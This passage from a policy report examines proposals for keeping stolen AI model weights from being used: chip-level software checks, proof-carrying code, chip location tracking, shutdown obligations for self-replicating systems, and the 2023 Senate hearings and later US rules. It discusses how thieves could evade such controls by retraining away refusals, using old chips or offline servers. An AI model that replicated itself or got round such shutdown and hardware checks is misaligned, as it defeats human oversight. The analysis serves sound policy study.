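It is impractical to forge the signature without the private key, and Russell pointed out that many internet browsers already make such a check. The signature shows who produced the software, but whether the software is safe depends on how carefully someone approved the producer. A hacker who breaks into a company to steal its weights may also steal its private key, and could then sign anything.

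For AI, the chip would have to check the weights as well as the program, because the same program can run a safe model or a dangerous one. This is difficult because weights are only a long table of numbers, which a chip cannot easily tell from other data, such as weather records. General tools such as the programming language Python pose a similar problem, because they read instructions from a file and carry them out. A chip that checked only Python's signature would let a user run almost anything through it.

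Russell preferred a method called proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. It needs no authority to approve producers, because each piece of software comes with a proof of its own safety:

1. Whoever is responsible for the machine writes a safety policy as exact rules.
2. The producer supplies the program together with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules.
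3. The machine works out, from the program itself, a logical statement that guarantees safety if it is true.
4. The machine checks that the proof establishes this statement, and runs the program only if it does.

For example, a program might add up ten numbers stored in positions 0 to 9, on a machine whose policy forbids reading any other position. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at 0 and goes up by one after each number. It reads position i only while i is less than 10. The proof must show that i is between 0 and 9 at every reading. This is true at the start, and it stays true because the counter only goes up and the program stops reading at 10. If someone changes the limit to 11, the program will also read position 10, so no valid proof can exist. Checking a finished proof is quick, even though finding one for a large program may be very hard.

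Proof-carrying code is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows how to write "do not help anyone make a biological weapon" as an exact rule about numbers. Russell acknowledged the broader problem that no one could yet define a safety test that would rule out the systems that threaten human survival and allow all the others. The rules that people can write exactly do not help much. A program that runs a language model does much the same multiplications whatever the weights are, so a proof that it stays within its own memory would be as valid for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. Proof-carrying code was a research direction in 2023, and Russell noted that it was not widely used even for ordinary software.

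### Objections to hardware checks, and where the idea stands

Russell called the change "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He suggested software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions of their software that run only on the new machines. This might persuade ordinary customers to upgrade, but a thief who already has a model and a program to run it does not need the new versions.

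Old chips are therefore a serious problem. Two of the 80-gigabyte chips that Nvidia already sold in 2023 can hold the largest LLaMA model, which takes up 130 gigabytes. Even if every new chip had the check and old chips soon became a tiny share of the world's computing power, a thief would need only a few old ones. A government could also build its own factories for tens of billions of dollars, a possibility Russell's argument leaves open, or take a new chip apart in a laboratory and try to disable the check.

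There is also the political objection that whoever keeps the list of approved producers decides what everyone's computer may run, a greater concentration of power than the one that worried Bengio. Proof-carrying code would remove the list, but someone would still have to write the safety policy.

At least one senator, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, took up the idea. At a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on 19 September 2023, she said that Congress should look at ways, "in time", to restrict all AI hardware to running only fundamentally safe systems. Congress has since paid more attention to the location of chips than to what runs on them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes location checks as a key proposal for stopping the large-scale smuggling that undermines export controls.

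In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. As in Russell's idea, the chip itself would enforce the rule. But Foster's check would apply to the chip's licence, so a licensed chip could run any model.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, is much milder than requiring chips that would not run unapproved software. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for security mechanisms on chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft prohibits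 features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a feasibility study.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives the reply within four milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The method doesn't show regulators what the chip is computing.

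Even this met resistance in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it on that scale.

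*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version of the bill. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 senators were still considering it for their annual defence bill. Even if the bill passes, a stolen model could run on any chip in a location its export licence allows.

### Switching off copies and recalling systems

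Russell took another proposal, the termination obligation, from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. It would require AI providers to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to shut down a system and "any copies or derived active artefacts created by that system". They would have to use this shutdown method under certain conditions, such as when the system began to replicate itself.

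The wording of the termination obligation covers copies that the system makes. It less clearly covers a copy that a thief makes, which a provider would find very hard to reach. A developer could design its software to stop unless it regularly received permission over the internet, but thieves control their own computers and can remove this check or write another program. Russell's checking hardware would make the obligation much stronger because the altered program would not run on it.

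Russell also wanted the government to remove a system from the market as soon as it showed unacceptable behaviour, possibly with a fine. His examples included breaking into other computers, defaming real people and giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons. He cited an exercise with students at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to produce them. Russell's rule would have taken those chatbots off the market in 2023 because it forbids the guidance itself, even though the exercise did not show that the students could have made a pathogen.

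A recall gives companies a strong reason to understand their systems before selling them. It doesn't directly affect thieves, who have no product on the market.

### One stolen model under three schemes

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American company's newest model, puts them on a server in its own country and trains away the refusals. The witnesses' proposals would apply at different stages:

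| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Compulsory security standards | Licensed, monitored staff; common cybersecurity rules under a treaty | Nothing aimed at theft |
| When the thief runs the copy | Fewer chips available abroad | Illegal without a licence | Chips that reject unapproved or unproven software |
| When the thief uses it to do harm | Nothing aimed at stolen copies | Countermeasures from the secure laboratories | Termination mechanism, if it still works |

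Amodei's proposal would have done the most to stop a thief from copying the model file, but it would have little effect once the file was abroad. Limits on chip exports would restrict how many copies the thief could run at once, but the thief could still run a few.

Bengio's licences would be more useful if the thief were a criminal gang that rented its server. The data centre's owner would have a legal duty to keep unlicensed models off its machines, and the police in any treaty country could seize them. Here the thief is a government, and under Bengio's plan that government's own regulator would enforce the rules. The secure laboratories could still help. If the American company noticed the theft, it could give them the original so they could study exactly what the thief's model could do. Otherwise, they would have to prepare for a model they knew nothing about.

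If Russell's hardware checked signatures, a stolen exact copy of a company's model would still run because its signature would be valid. A copy retrained to remove its refusals would not run, because retraining changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. The thief would be left with a model that still refuses dangerous requests, although people can sometimes persuade a model to answer them. To block the exact copy too, the company could change its own model slightly, sign the new version and ask chip makers to cancel the old signature. A server that never connects to the internet would not receive the cancellation and could keep running the copy, unless its chips were designed to stop working without regular updates.

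Proof-carrying code would restrict the thief and the owner equally. Either could run the company's model on the new machines only if someone had proved it safe, and then only within the limits of the safety policy. America might still lose the lead that Amodei wanted to protect, but the theft would no longer give anyone a dangerous model.

All of this assumes that the foreign government has only the new chips. If it kept some old ones, Russell's checks would not apply, and Bengio's countermeasures would be the main protection left after the theft. The laboratories that were supposed to develop those countermeasures did not exist in July 2023.

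## What senators asked about theft and leaks

No senator raised the theft of AI models during the hearing, which lasted two and a quarter hours. It came up only because Amodei mentioned it. The senators had written proposals from Amodei, Bengio and Russell before the questions began, but they didn't ask Amodei what his security standards should require, Bengio what a licence holder should do to protect a model, or Russell how a chip could refuse to run a stolen copy. They did ask about models that companies publish and about the factories that make chips.

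### The standards Blumenthal wanted in a law

Blumenthal opened with a list of standards that he thought the two parties were coming to agree on, which did not include protecting models from theft. Under these standards, companies doing high-risk AI development would need a licence. Objective third parties, or preferably a new government body, would test and audit their systems. The law would limit certain uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare. It would also require transparency about models' limits and uses, including watermarks, labels and access to data for researchers.

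Blumenthal did not suggest making secure storage a condition of a licence or part of an audit, though he had probably seen Amodei's request for compulsory cybersecurity standards. He said he had read each witness's testimony, and he repeated the three causes of rapid progress that Amodei gives a few pages before the request: the quantity of chips, their speed and better algorithms.

His complaint that the White House commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable" also applies to the companies' pledge to guard their weights, but when he returned to it late in the hearing, his example was testing. Anthropic had worked for months with leading biosecurity experts, while another company, as he recalled, had basically used graduate students for the same task. No law set a minimum for this testing, and security has the same problem. Two companies could both say they had kept their promise even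 if one had prepared for a foreign intelligence service and the other for little more than a stolen password.

Hawley said his priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. Model theft would fit most naturally under national security, and he discussed it in that context in his second round of questions.

### Elections, Google and musicians

Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Amodei suggested a legal requirement to label AI-generated content. Bengio agreed but warned that not everyone would obey such a law, because people could already download model weights and adapt them cheaply. He said he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited "fixes" anyway, Bengio suggested stopping the release of large pretrained models. He thought the government could achieve this because very few companies could train them. Blumenthal moved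 on to Russell without asking who would decide which models were too dangerous to release, or what to do about those already public.

Hawley spent his first round on who controls AI companies. Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 per cent, and Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei said Google was not currently doing this and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. The Press Herald reported that Anthropic relied on Google's data centres to run its models. That would have been a good reason to ask about security, because a company that rents its computers has to trust the owner's staff and safeguards as well as its own, but Hawley was more interested in what Google might do to consumers.

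Klobuchar asked about fake political videos, phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice, and researchers' access to social media data. Blackburn asked about privacy and Nashville's musicians. Blackburn was the only senator who used the word "steal", and she meant AI taking artists' work.

Russell told Blackburn how trade secrets could leak through a chatbot. If an employee types confidential information into the chatbot and the developer trains the next model on it, a competitor might get the information out by asking for it. Securing the model's weights would not prevent this, because the competitor does not need access to them.

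In the second round, Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures against superhuman AI were within reach. Russell's answer included his plan for computers that run only software they can prove safe. Of the proposals the witnesses made aloud, this one would have done the most to stop a thief from using a stolen model. Blumenthal said he had more questions but gave the floor to Hawley, who took up a different proposal.

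### Hawley and Amodei on the supply chain

Hawley reminded Amodei that his first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, and said that Amodei had "immediately" given chips as an example. Hawley asked where most chips were made. In his written testimony, Amodei listed chips second and trained models third, and made a specific request only about trained models.

Amodei said that AI production has bottlenecks, ranging from chip-making equipment to chips to the finished systems. Developers have to store these systems on a server, and they "in theory, could be stolen or released in an uncontrolled way". Hawley asked again where the chips came from.

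Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates many of the chips, and Nvidia, the American company that sells them as GPUs. Hawley asked whether Congress should limit or even prohibit components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and suggested thinking "a little bit in the other direction", about whether products of America's own supply chain end up in the wrong places. He said Anthropic had worried about this with its models and had published a blog post about it that day. He said a company might spend millions of dollars, and perhaps someday billions, training a system and would not want "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization" to steal it and use it irresponsibly.

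Amodei's description of model theft was the fullest anyone gave at the hearing, at fewer than eighty words. The Anthropic post he mentioned recommended two-party control and security requirements for government suppliers. Hawley then said he would approach the problem "from a slightly different angle" and asked what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production, rather than which of these measures Congress should put into law.

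Amodei replied that a very large fraction of the chips pass through Taiwan at some point. Russell said that if China invaded Taiwan the next day, the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble", although he understood that there were plans to sabotage TSMC's operations to keep China from taking them over. Hawley said that this was the best case, and that the whole world might have to do without the chips. He called Amodei's point about securing supply chains "absolutely critical" and urged "strategic decoupling" from China, or reducing economic dependence on it, wherever possible in the supply chain.

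Amodei used his last turn to agree that America should build chip factories faster, because some dangerous uses of AI might be two to three years away and the factories were five to seven years away. He did not return to the subject of models. Hawley answered "Yes. Good." and changed the subject to Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual material for OpenAI's chatbot, for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

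Hawley and Amodei could agree so easily because they were worried about different ways the same supply chain could fail. Hawley worried that a war could cut the United States off from the Taiwanese chips it depends on. Amodei worried mostly that an adversary could steal the models that American companies make. Chips were part of both concerns, because the United States buys them from Taiwan and also tries to keep the best ones from China.

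The remedies are different too. A new factory in America would help in a blockade but would not protect a model on a server. Decoupling reduces trade with China, which a hacker doesn't need, although it might leave a spy fewer business contacts to exploit. Hawley's question about Chinese components was more relevant to theft than either man noted, because a component with a hidden flaw could let a spy into the server that holds the weights.

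Amodei was partly responsible for the confusion. He had chosen the term, he said that theft was possible "in theory", and in both replies he left out the legal duty he had requested in writing. Hawley's worry about Taiwan was also reasonable, but by the end of the exchange Hawley had endorsed Amodei's first recommendation without discussing the part about models.

### Rivals and accident reports

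Still on national security, Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell thought Britain was the closest. He had visited China a month earlier and believed that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat it then posed, because its developers had mostly built "copycat systems" that were much worse than the originals. He added that China openly intended to lead the world. Nobody at the hearing pointed out that, if Russell was right about the gap, there was more reason to worry about theft, because a country that is behind gains more from a stolen frontier model than one that has nearly caught up.

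Bengio suggested starting his proposed network of secure laboratories with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He wanted some of the laboratories' research kept secret, but he did not say whether companies should protect their commercial models in the same way.

Blumenthal then raised incident reporting. Aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents, he said, but an AI company that has an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident can keep it secret. All three witnesses supported a duty to report. They were discussing product failures, not theft, but the duty could usefully cover break-ins too, so that other companies would learn how the thieves got in and the government would know which model they had stolen.

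Mark Warner, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to President Biden the day before the hearing. AI makers had told his committee that they did not know how best to report malicious activity, such as intrusions into their networks, according to The Washington Times (2023).

### What the witnesses would do first

In his last round of questions, Hawley asked the witnesses for one or at most two things that Congress should do right away. Russell wanted a regulatory agency, and he wanted systems that behave unacceptably taken off the market. Bengio added that safety should get as much investment as making AI more capable, and said the money could go to hardware, cybersecurity or national security. Amodei chose testing and auditing, and urged Congress to act quickly. He wanted rules in place for 2025 or 2026, and saw "some chance" that even 2024 would matter.

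Only Bengio mentioned cybersecurity in his answer. He may have meant protecting AI companies from hackers, or protecting everyone else from hackers who use AI. He said the purpose was "to protect the public", which fits either meaning. Hawley thanked him and called on Amodei.

Amodei's choice is more surprising, because he had put supply-chain security first in his own list. He described testing as scaffolding for later rules on many other concerns. That works for dangers that show up in a model's behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But testing a model can't show whether its developer has secured its servers, so an auditor would have to inspect the company as well. A law on testing could require such an inspection, but Amodei did not suggest one when Hawley asked.

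In this round, none of the three experts clearly named theft when given the chance to say what mattered most, which gave senators one more reason to pass over it.

### Models that are "open source or are leaked"

In one of his last questions, Blumenthal returned to models that "are open source or are leaked to the public", grouping models that companies chose to publish with those they failed to keep secret. He acknowledged that openness helps research. His first example of harm was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that a group had adapted to make sexual images of people without their consent.

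Blumenthal's second example was LLaMA. He said Meta had released the first version without much consideration of risk, and that "it was leaked or it was somehow made known". His uncertainty is understandable, since Meta had given the weights to selected researchers before they appeared online. In a June letter to Meta, he and Hawley had written that the full model spread "regrettably, but predictably". They blamed how Meta released the model more than whoever had uploaded it. Blumenthal thought the second version came with better documentation of Meta's safety work, but he suspected business reasons were still driving the company.

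Bengio, who answered first, said that publishing a dangerous system makes it available to all bad actors, and that as systems improve, they will need less expertise and no huge computing resources to use one. The companies that had signed the White House commitments probably disagreed about which systems were dangerous, so he wanted the government to define this, keep the definition updated, and make sure someone carefully evaluated future models before release. He had supported open source throughout his career and thought that only a tiny minority of open code was a problem. About that minority, he repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

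Bengio also worried about the code that universities publish. Universities usually can't afford to train the largest models, but a rich bad actor could use their code to build something dangerous. He proposed ethics review boards for AI research like those in biology and medicine.

Amodei agreed with Bengio, but his concern was the larger models still to come. He had no strong objection to open models of small or medium size, or perhaps to any released so far. After an uncontrolled release, he said, a developer can no longer revoke a user's access or change the model: "It's entirely out of your hands." He said there might be ways to publish a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove, and he wanted the committee to challenge supporters of open release, none of whom were on the panel, to find them. He also called "open source" a misnomer for these models, because the term usually suggests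 small developers who improve their work quickly, while these models came from much larger companies.

Russell also wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it, and the model to its source. He wanted publishers to think about liability. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, a warning on the packet not to use more than three ounces in one place would not excuse the company.

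These replies suit a company that publishes a model on purpose, and they partly suit the LLaMA case. An evaluation might have persuaded Meta to share the weights with fewer people, and the threat of liability might have made it vet those people better. The replies are much less useful against a break-in, because a thief can take a model before an ethics board or an evaluation has reviewed it. Russell's supermarket chose to sell uranium, so a closer comparison for theft would be a company that stored uranium in an unlocked shed. Courts might well hold that company liable for carelessness, and a similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to improve their security. Neither Russell nor Blumenthal extended the comparison to theft.

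### How much attention theft received

The escape of models came up in three exchanges: Bengio's warning about published weights in the first round, Hawley's questions about the supply chain, and Blumenthal's late question about open and leaked models. Only in the supply-chain exchange did anyone describe a thief. It takes up about two of the 38 pages of the printed transcript, and Taiwan takes up more of those pages than theft does. A search of the spoken part of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, leaving out the prepared statements, gives these counts:

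| Word | Times spoken | Who used it, and about what |
|---|---|---|
| theft | 0 | – |
| stolen | 1 | Amodei, on models stored on servers |
| steal | 2 | Amodei, on models; Blackburn, on artists' work |
| weights | 1 | Bengio, on models already made public |
| leaked | 2 | Blumenthal, on open models and LLaMA |
| cybersecurity | 2 | Bengio, on expertise that attackers lack and on investment in safety |
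| Taiwan | 7 | Hawley, Amodei and Russell, on chips |
| open source | about 20 | Blumenthal and all three witnesses |

Amodei's opening statement mentioned "the security of AI models stored on the servers of companies like ours" without using any word in the table, so the word count missed it. But reading the whole transcript leads to the same conclusion, because no senator asked how to prevent a theft.

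Senators could have asked more in written questions, and Blumenthal said he might have some, but neither the printed volume nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing contains any. Senators may still have asked in private. Amodei had offered them confidential briefings, and Blumenthal mentioned an earlier conversation with him, though the part he recalled was about biological testing.

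The senators' own accounts of the hearing do not mention theft. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists three subjects of his questions: Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, "safeguarding our A.I. supply chains", and jobs moved overseas. A reader would have no reason to think that the supply chain included an AI model stored on a server. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* has separate headings for national security and open-source models. Under national security, it covers China's progress and the need for international cooperation. It omits the supply-chain exchange, which is natural in a press release about Blumenthal's own questions.

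Journalists had Amodei's opening statement, and most led with biological weapons. Bloomberg came closest to his meaning by describing supply chains that run from semiconductors to "their resulting models", but it did not explain that anyone might steal the models. Kasperowicz (2023) reported in Fox News's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* that Amodei wanted limits on exporting equipment used to develop AI. The Washington Times mentioned "AI supply-chain security" in one sentence and brought up insider threats only when describing the White House pledges. IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*, written for privacy professionals, focused on a new agency and on testing.

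Law firms wrote longer summaries, but these also lost the point about theft. Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023) reports that Amodei noted many bottlenecks in semiconductor manufacturing, but omits that he included finished models among the bottlenecks. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) correctly reports that he redirected Hawley's question about Chinese parts, but describes him as worried about American "components" reaching adversaries, when his example was a trained model. Both firms seem to have understood "supply chain" as Hawley did and interpreted Amodei's answers to fit.

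Even the Center for AI Policy, which shared the witnesses' fears and wanted stronger AI regulation, passed over theft. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) collects quotations about global security risks, but none is about theft. Those from Amodei are about biological attacks and safety tests.

### Neglected, or part of something larger?

In the senators' defence, they had arguably included theft in larger policies. A licensing regime can make security a condition of the licence, and Blumenthal put licensing first in his list. Hawley wanted to decouple from China "at every point in the supply chain that we can", and Amodei had just told him that stored models were one of those points. The senators also did not have to decide how a company should guard its servers in a hearing on general principles.

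This defence is fairly convincing for leaks and open releases. Blumenthal raised them himself, gave examples, and heard three proposals that would fit into a system of licences and tests. The evidence is weak for theft by outsiders. If the senators had thought of licensing as a protection against thieves, one of them would probably have asked what a licence holder must do to protect a model from theft. If Hawley had meant decoupling to include espionage, he had a good opportunity to say so when Amodei mentioned a "state actor", but he went back to discussing Taiwan.

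The senators therefore seem to have neglected theft that afternoon, though for understandable reasons. They knew of a leaked model but could not name a frontier model that a foreign government had stolen. An election was coming, and they had spent years on the harms of social media. Only two senators stayed to ask questions in the later rounds. Senators may also prefer to discuss foreign espionage behind closed doors, and the Intelligence Committee is better placed to do that than a subcommittee on privacy and technology. The framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September is better evidence of what they intended to put in a law than a few hours of questions.

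## Proposals and rules from September 2023 to January 2025

Six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. Over the next sixteen months, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out part of it, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published their own plan, and Commerce put export controls on the weights of some models. All of these dealt with who may hold a powerful model or how its developer protects it, and the government was enforcing none of them by mid-May 2025.

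Four questions help compare these texts with what the witnesses had asked for. Does the text cover the theft of models from a company's servers? Does it bind anyone? Who decides how good the security has to be? Does the text, or any of its sponsors, credit the July hearing?

A later rule's resemblance to the testimony does not show that the testimony led to it. The White House had announced the companies' pledge to guard their weights four days before Amodei spoke, and Altman had asked for licences in May. Amodei was also briefing officials in private, so even a rule he inspired might not have resulted from the hearing. Better evidence would be a sponsor who credited a witness, or an unusual demand that nobody had made before 25 July.

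### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators announced their framework on 8 September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as copied in AGORA, would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The conditions did not include security against theft. An oversight body might have treated it as part of risk management, but a company could have argued that Congress had listed its requirements and left security out.

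Models do appear under national security, where the senators wanted Congress to use export controls and sanctions to "limit the transfer of advanced A.I. models, hardware and related equipment" to China, Russia and other adversaries. These measures would cover all three links of Amodei's supply chain. Export controls can stop an American company from selling a model to a Chinese buyer, and they let the government punish an employee who sends one abroad. But they rely on people applying for licences, which a foreign hacker wouldn't do, and nothing in the framework required a company to make its models harder to steal.

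The export clause is also the part of the framework that the July hearing is most likely to have influenced. Blumenthal's list of standards on 25 July did not include export controls, but Hawley endorsed Amodei's point about supply chains that day, and six weeks later the framework included controls on models, chips and equipment. A simpler explanation is that the senators were building on existing policy. The government already restricted exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and Blumenthal described those restrictions in September as a first step, so the senators could have thought of adding models without Amodei's help.

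The licensing proposal has even more possible sources. Altman had asked for licensing in May, and CSET pointed out that its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Blumenthal gave credit only in general terms, saying in September that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others", and he named none of the July witnesses.

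The framework was not legally binding. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley did not jointly introduce a bill on overseeing advanced models until 2025.

### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee met to discuss the framework with Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Security came up more often than in July, partly because Smith had included it in his proposals.

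Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, suggested licensing data centres that run highly capable models. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, and developers would have to use only licensed data centres, a duty Smith called "know your cloud". He thought these requirements, together with new export controls, could help keep frontier models from adversaries.

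Amodei had wanted the developer to meet a security standard, while Smith put much of the duty on the data centre's owner. Smith's approach makes sense when a developer rents its computers, as Anthropic did, but it does little about the risk from the developer's own engineers. It would also have suited Microsoft, which already ran large data centres and could afford to meet strict requirements. Microsoft's size did not guarantee good security, however. In July 2023 it had disclosed that hackers based in China had read the email of about 25 organisations, including American government agencies.

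Ossoff, who had not spoken in July, asked whether people would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it. Smith thought the licence should mostly cover deployment. He compared the model to a new Boeing aeroplane, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before an airline may fly it. A deployment licence comes too late to prevent theft, because a thief can copy a model on the day its training ends. Smith also suggested that developers might have to tell an authority when a large training run begins, which would at least give the authority time to ask about security.

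The record of a later Senate Judiciary Committee hearing describes the problem better than anything the senators said in July. Ossoff pointed out that a dangerous model is "relatively lightweight to transport" once trained, and asked how anyone could police a copy on an offline device. Hartzog answered that perfect control was not possible and would take a level of surveillance never seen before. Dally agreed that models are very portable and said that even the largest would fit on a big USB drive.

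Dally concluded from this that the government should regulate how people use models rather than how developers create them, since developers could train them in another country. But if nobody can find a copy on a USB drive, that is at least as good a reason to guard the original before someone copies it. Dally also told the senators that no country or company controls a choke point in AI. Nvidia had an interest in that view, because a government that believed in choke points would restrict sales of Nvidia's chips.

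This time Blumenthal raised theft, asking Smith how American companies with research centres in China could prevent "that technology from being stolen". Smith replied that Microsoft was careful about which services it offered and to whom. He then proposed a single export regime for the three technologies he thought America led in: chips, cloud computing and models. Under it, the United States might let Nvidia sell chips to a country it had some qualms about, provided they went to a trusted, licensed data centre whose operator knew its customers and kept the model secure.

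Hawley had earlier asked whether a Microsoft engineer in China could read what American children typed into the company's chatbot. Smith said he did not believe so and promised to check. If Hawley had asked the same about model weights, the subcommittee might have had its first discussion of insider threats. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, thought that Congress was "not nearly ready" to craft a proper bill and would more likely take baby steps. Congress took no steps on security over the next year and a half.

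### The duty to report how weights are protected

The executive branch moved faster, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights".

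The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own limits, the reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at the limit would take about eleven and a half days to train a model at the limit if it ran at its full theoretical speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed.

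For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. This fits Amodei's worry about biology, but he had been describing general-purpose language models, which had the higher limit. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the higher limit, so GPT-4 would have been too small to fall under the duty automatically.

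Biden's order was clear on two of the four questions. It covered stored models, and it bound companies. But it set no required level of protection, so each company still decided for itself how much was enough. A developer that reported using two-party control and keeping its weights on isolated machines would have complied, and so would one that reported that every engineer had the password, as long as both reports were accurate.

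Reporting is still useful because an executive who has to describe the company's security to the government may want to improve it first, and officials who read several reports can see which company is furthest behind. The order also gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI and large models. This matches fairly closely a request in Anthropic's post from the day of the hearing, which asked NIST to extend that framework, though NIST was the natural author anyway because the framework was its own. NIST's guidance, published in July 2024, recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access, but following it is voluntary.

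Neither the reporting section of the order nor Commerce's later proposal cites the July hearing. The White House commitments are a more likely source for the order's clause on model weights, because the same administration had negotiated them three months earlier. The companies had already promised to invest in protecting their weights, and the order required them to tell the government what they had done to protect them.

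Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked like this:

1. A company that had passed one of the limits, or planned to within six months, would notify the bureau by email once a quarter.
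2. The bureau would send questions, including questions about who held the weights and how the company protected them. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them, and it would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

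The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the limits, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, a small burden for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computers. The bureau also acknowledged that the limit on models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the system was for the next generation of models.

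The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information about industries that the national defence may need. The department therefore had to explain how these AI models mattered to national defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would build the models into their products, so officials needed to know which ones were reliable and hard to tamper with. It added that the government might have to ensure that safeguards existed "to prevent the theft or misuse" of models by foreign adversaries or terrorists.

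That legal basis also limited Commerce's power. Under the proposal, it could learn that a company was guarding its weights badly but could not order an improvement. The reports would also have created a risk, because a file describing how every leading developer protects its models would be very useful to a spy. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

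On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum that the White House published as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It directed the intelligence agencies to identify the critical points of the AI supply chain and the ways foreign actors might compromise them. This was close to how Amodei had described the problem, but the memorandum placed no new security duties on AI companies.

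Republicans had objected from the start that a law about wartime production was the wrong tool for regulating software, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal the order. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce never finalized its proposal. The survey answers were confidential, so the public does not know what the government learned about the companies' security during the year it surveyed them.

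### Romney's plan and the bill that followed

The proposal closest to Amodei's written request came from four senators who did not sit on the subcommittee. On 16 April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine published a *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. The framework would have covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or built for one of those four fields.

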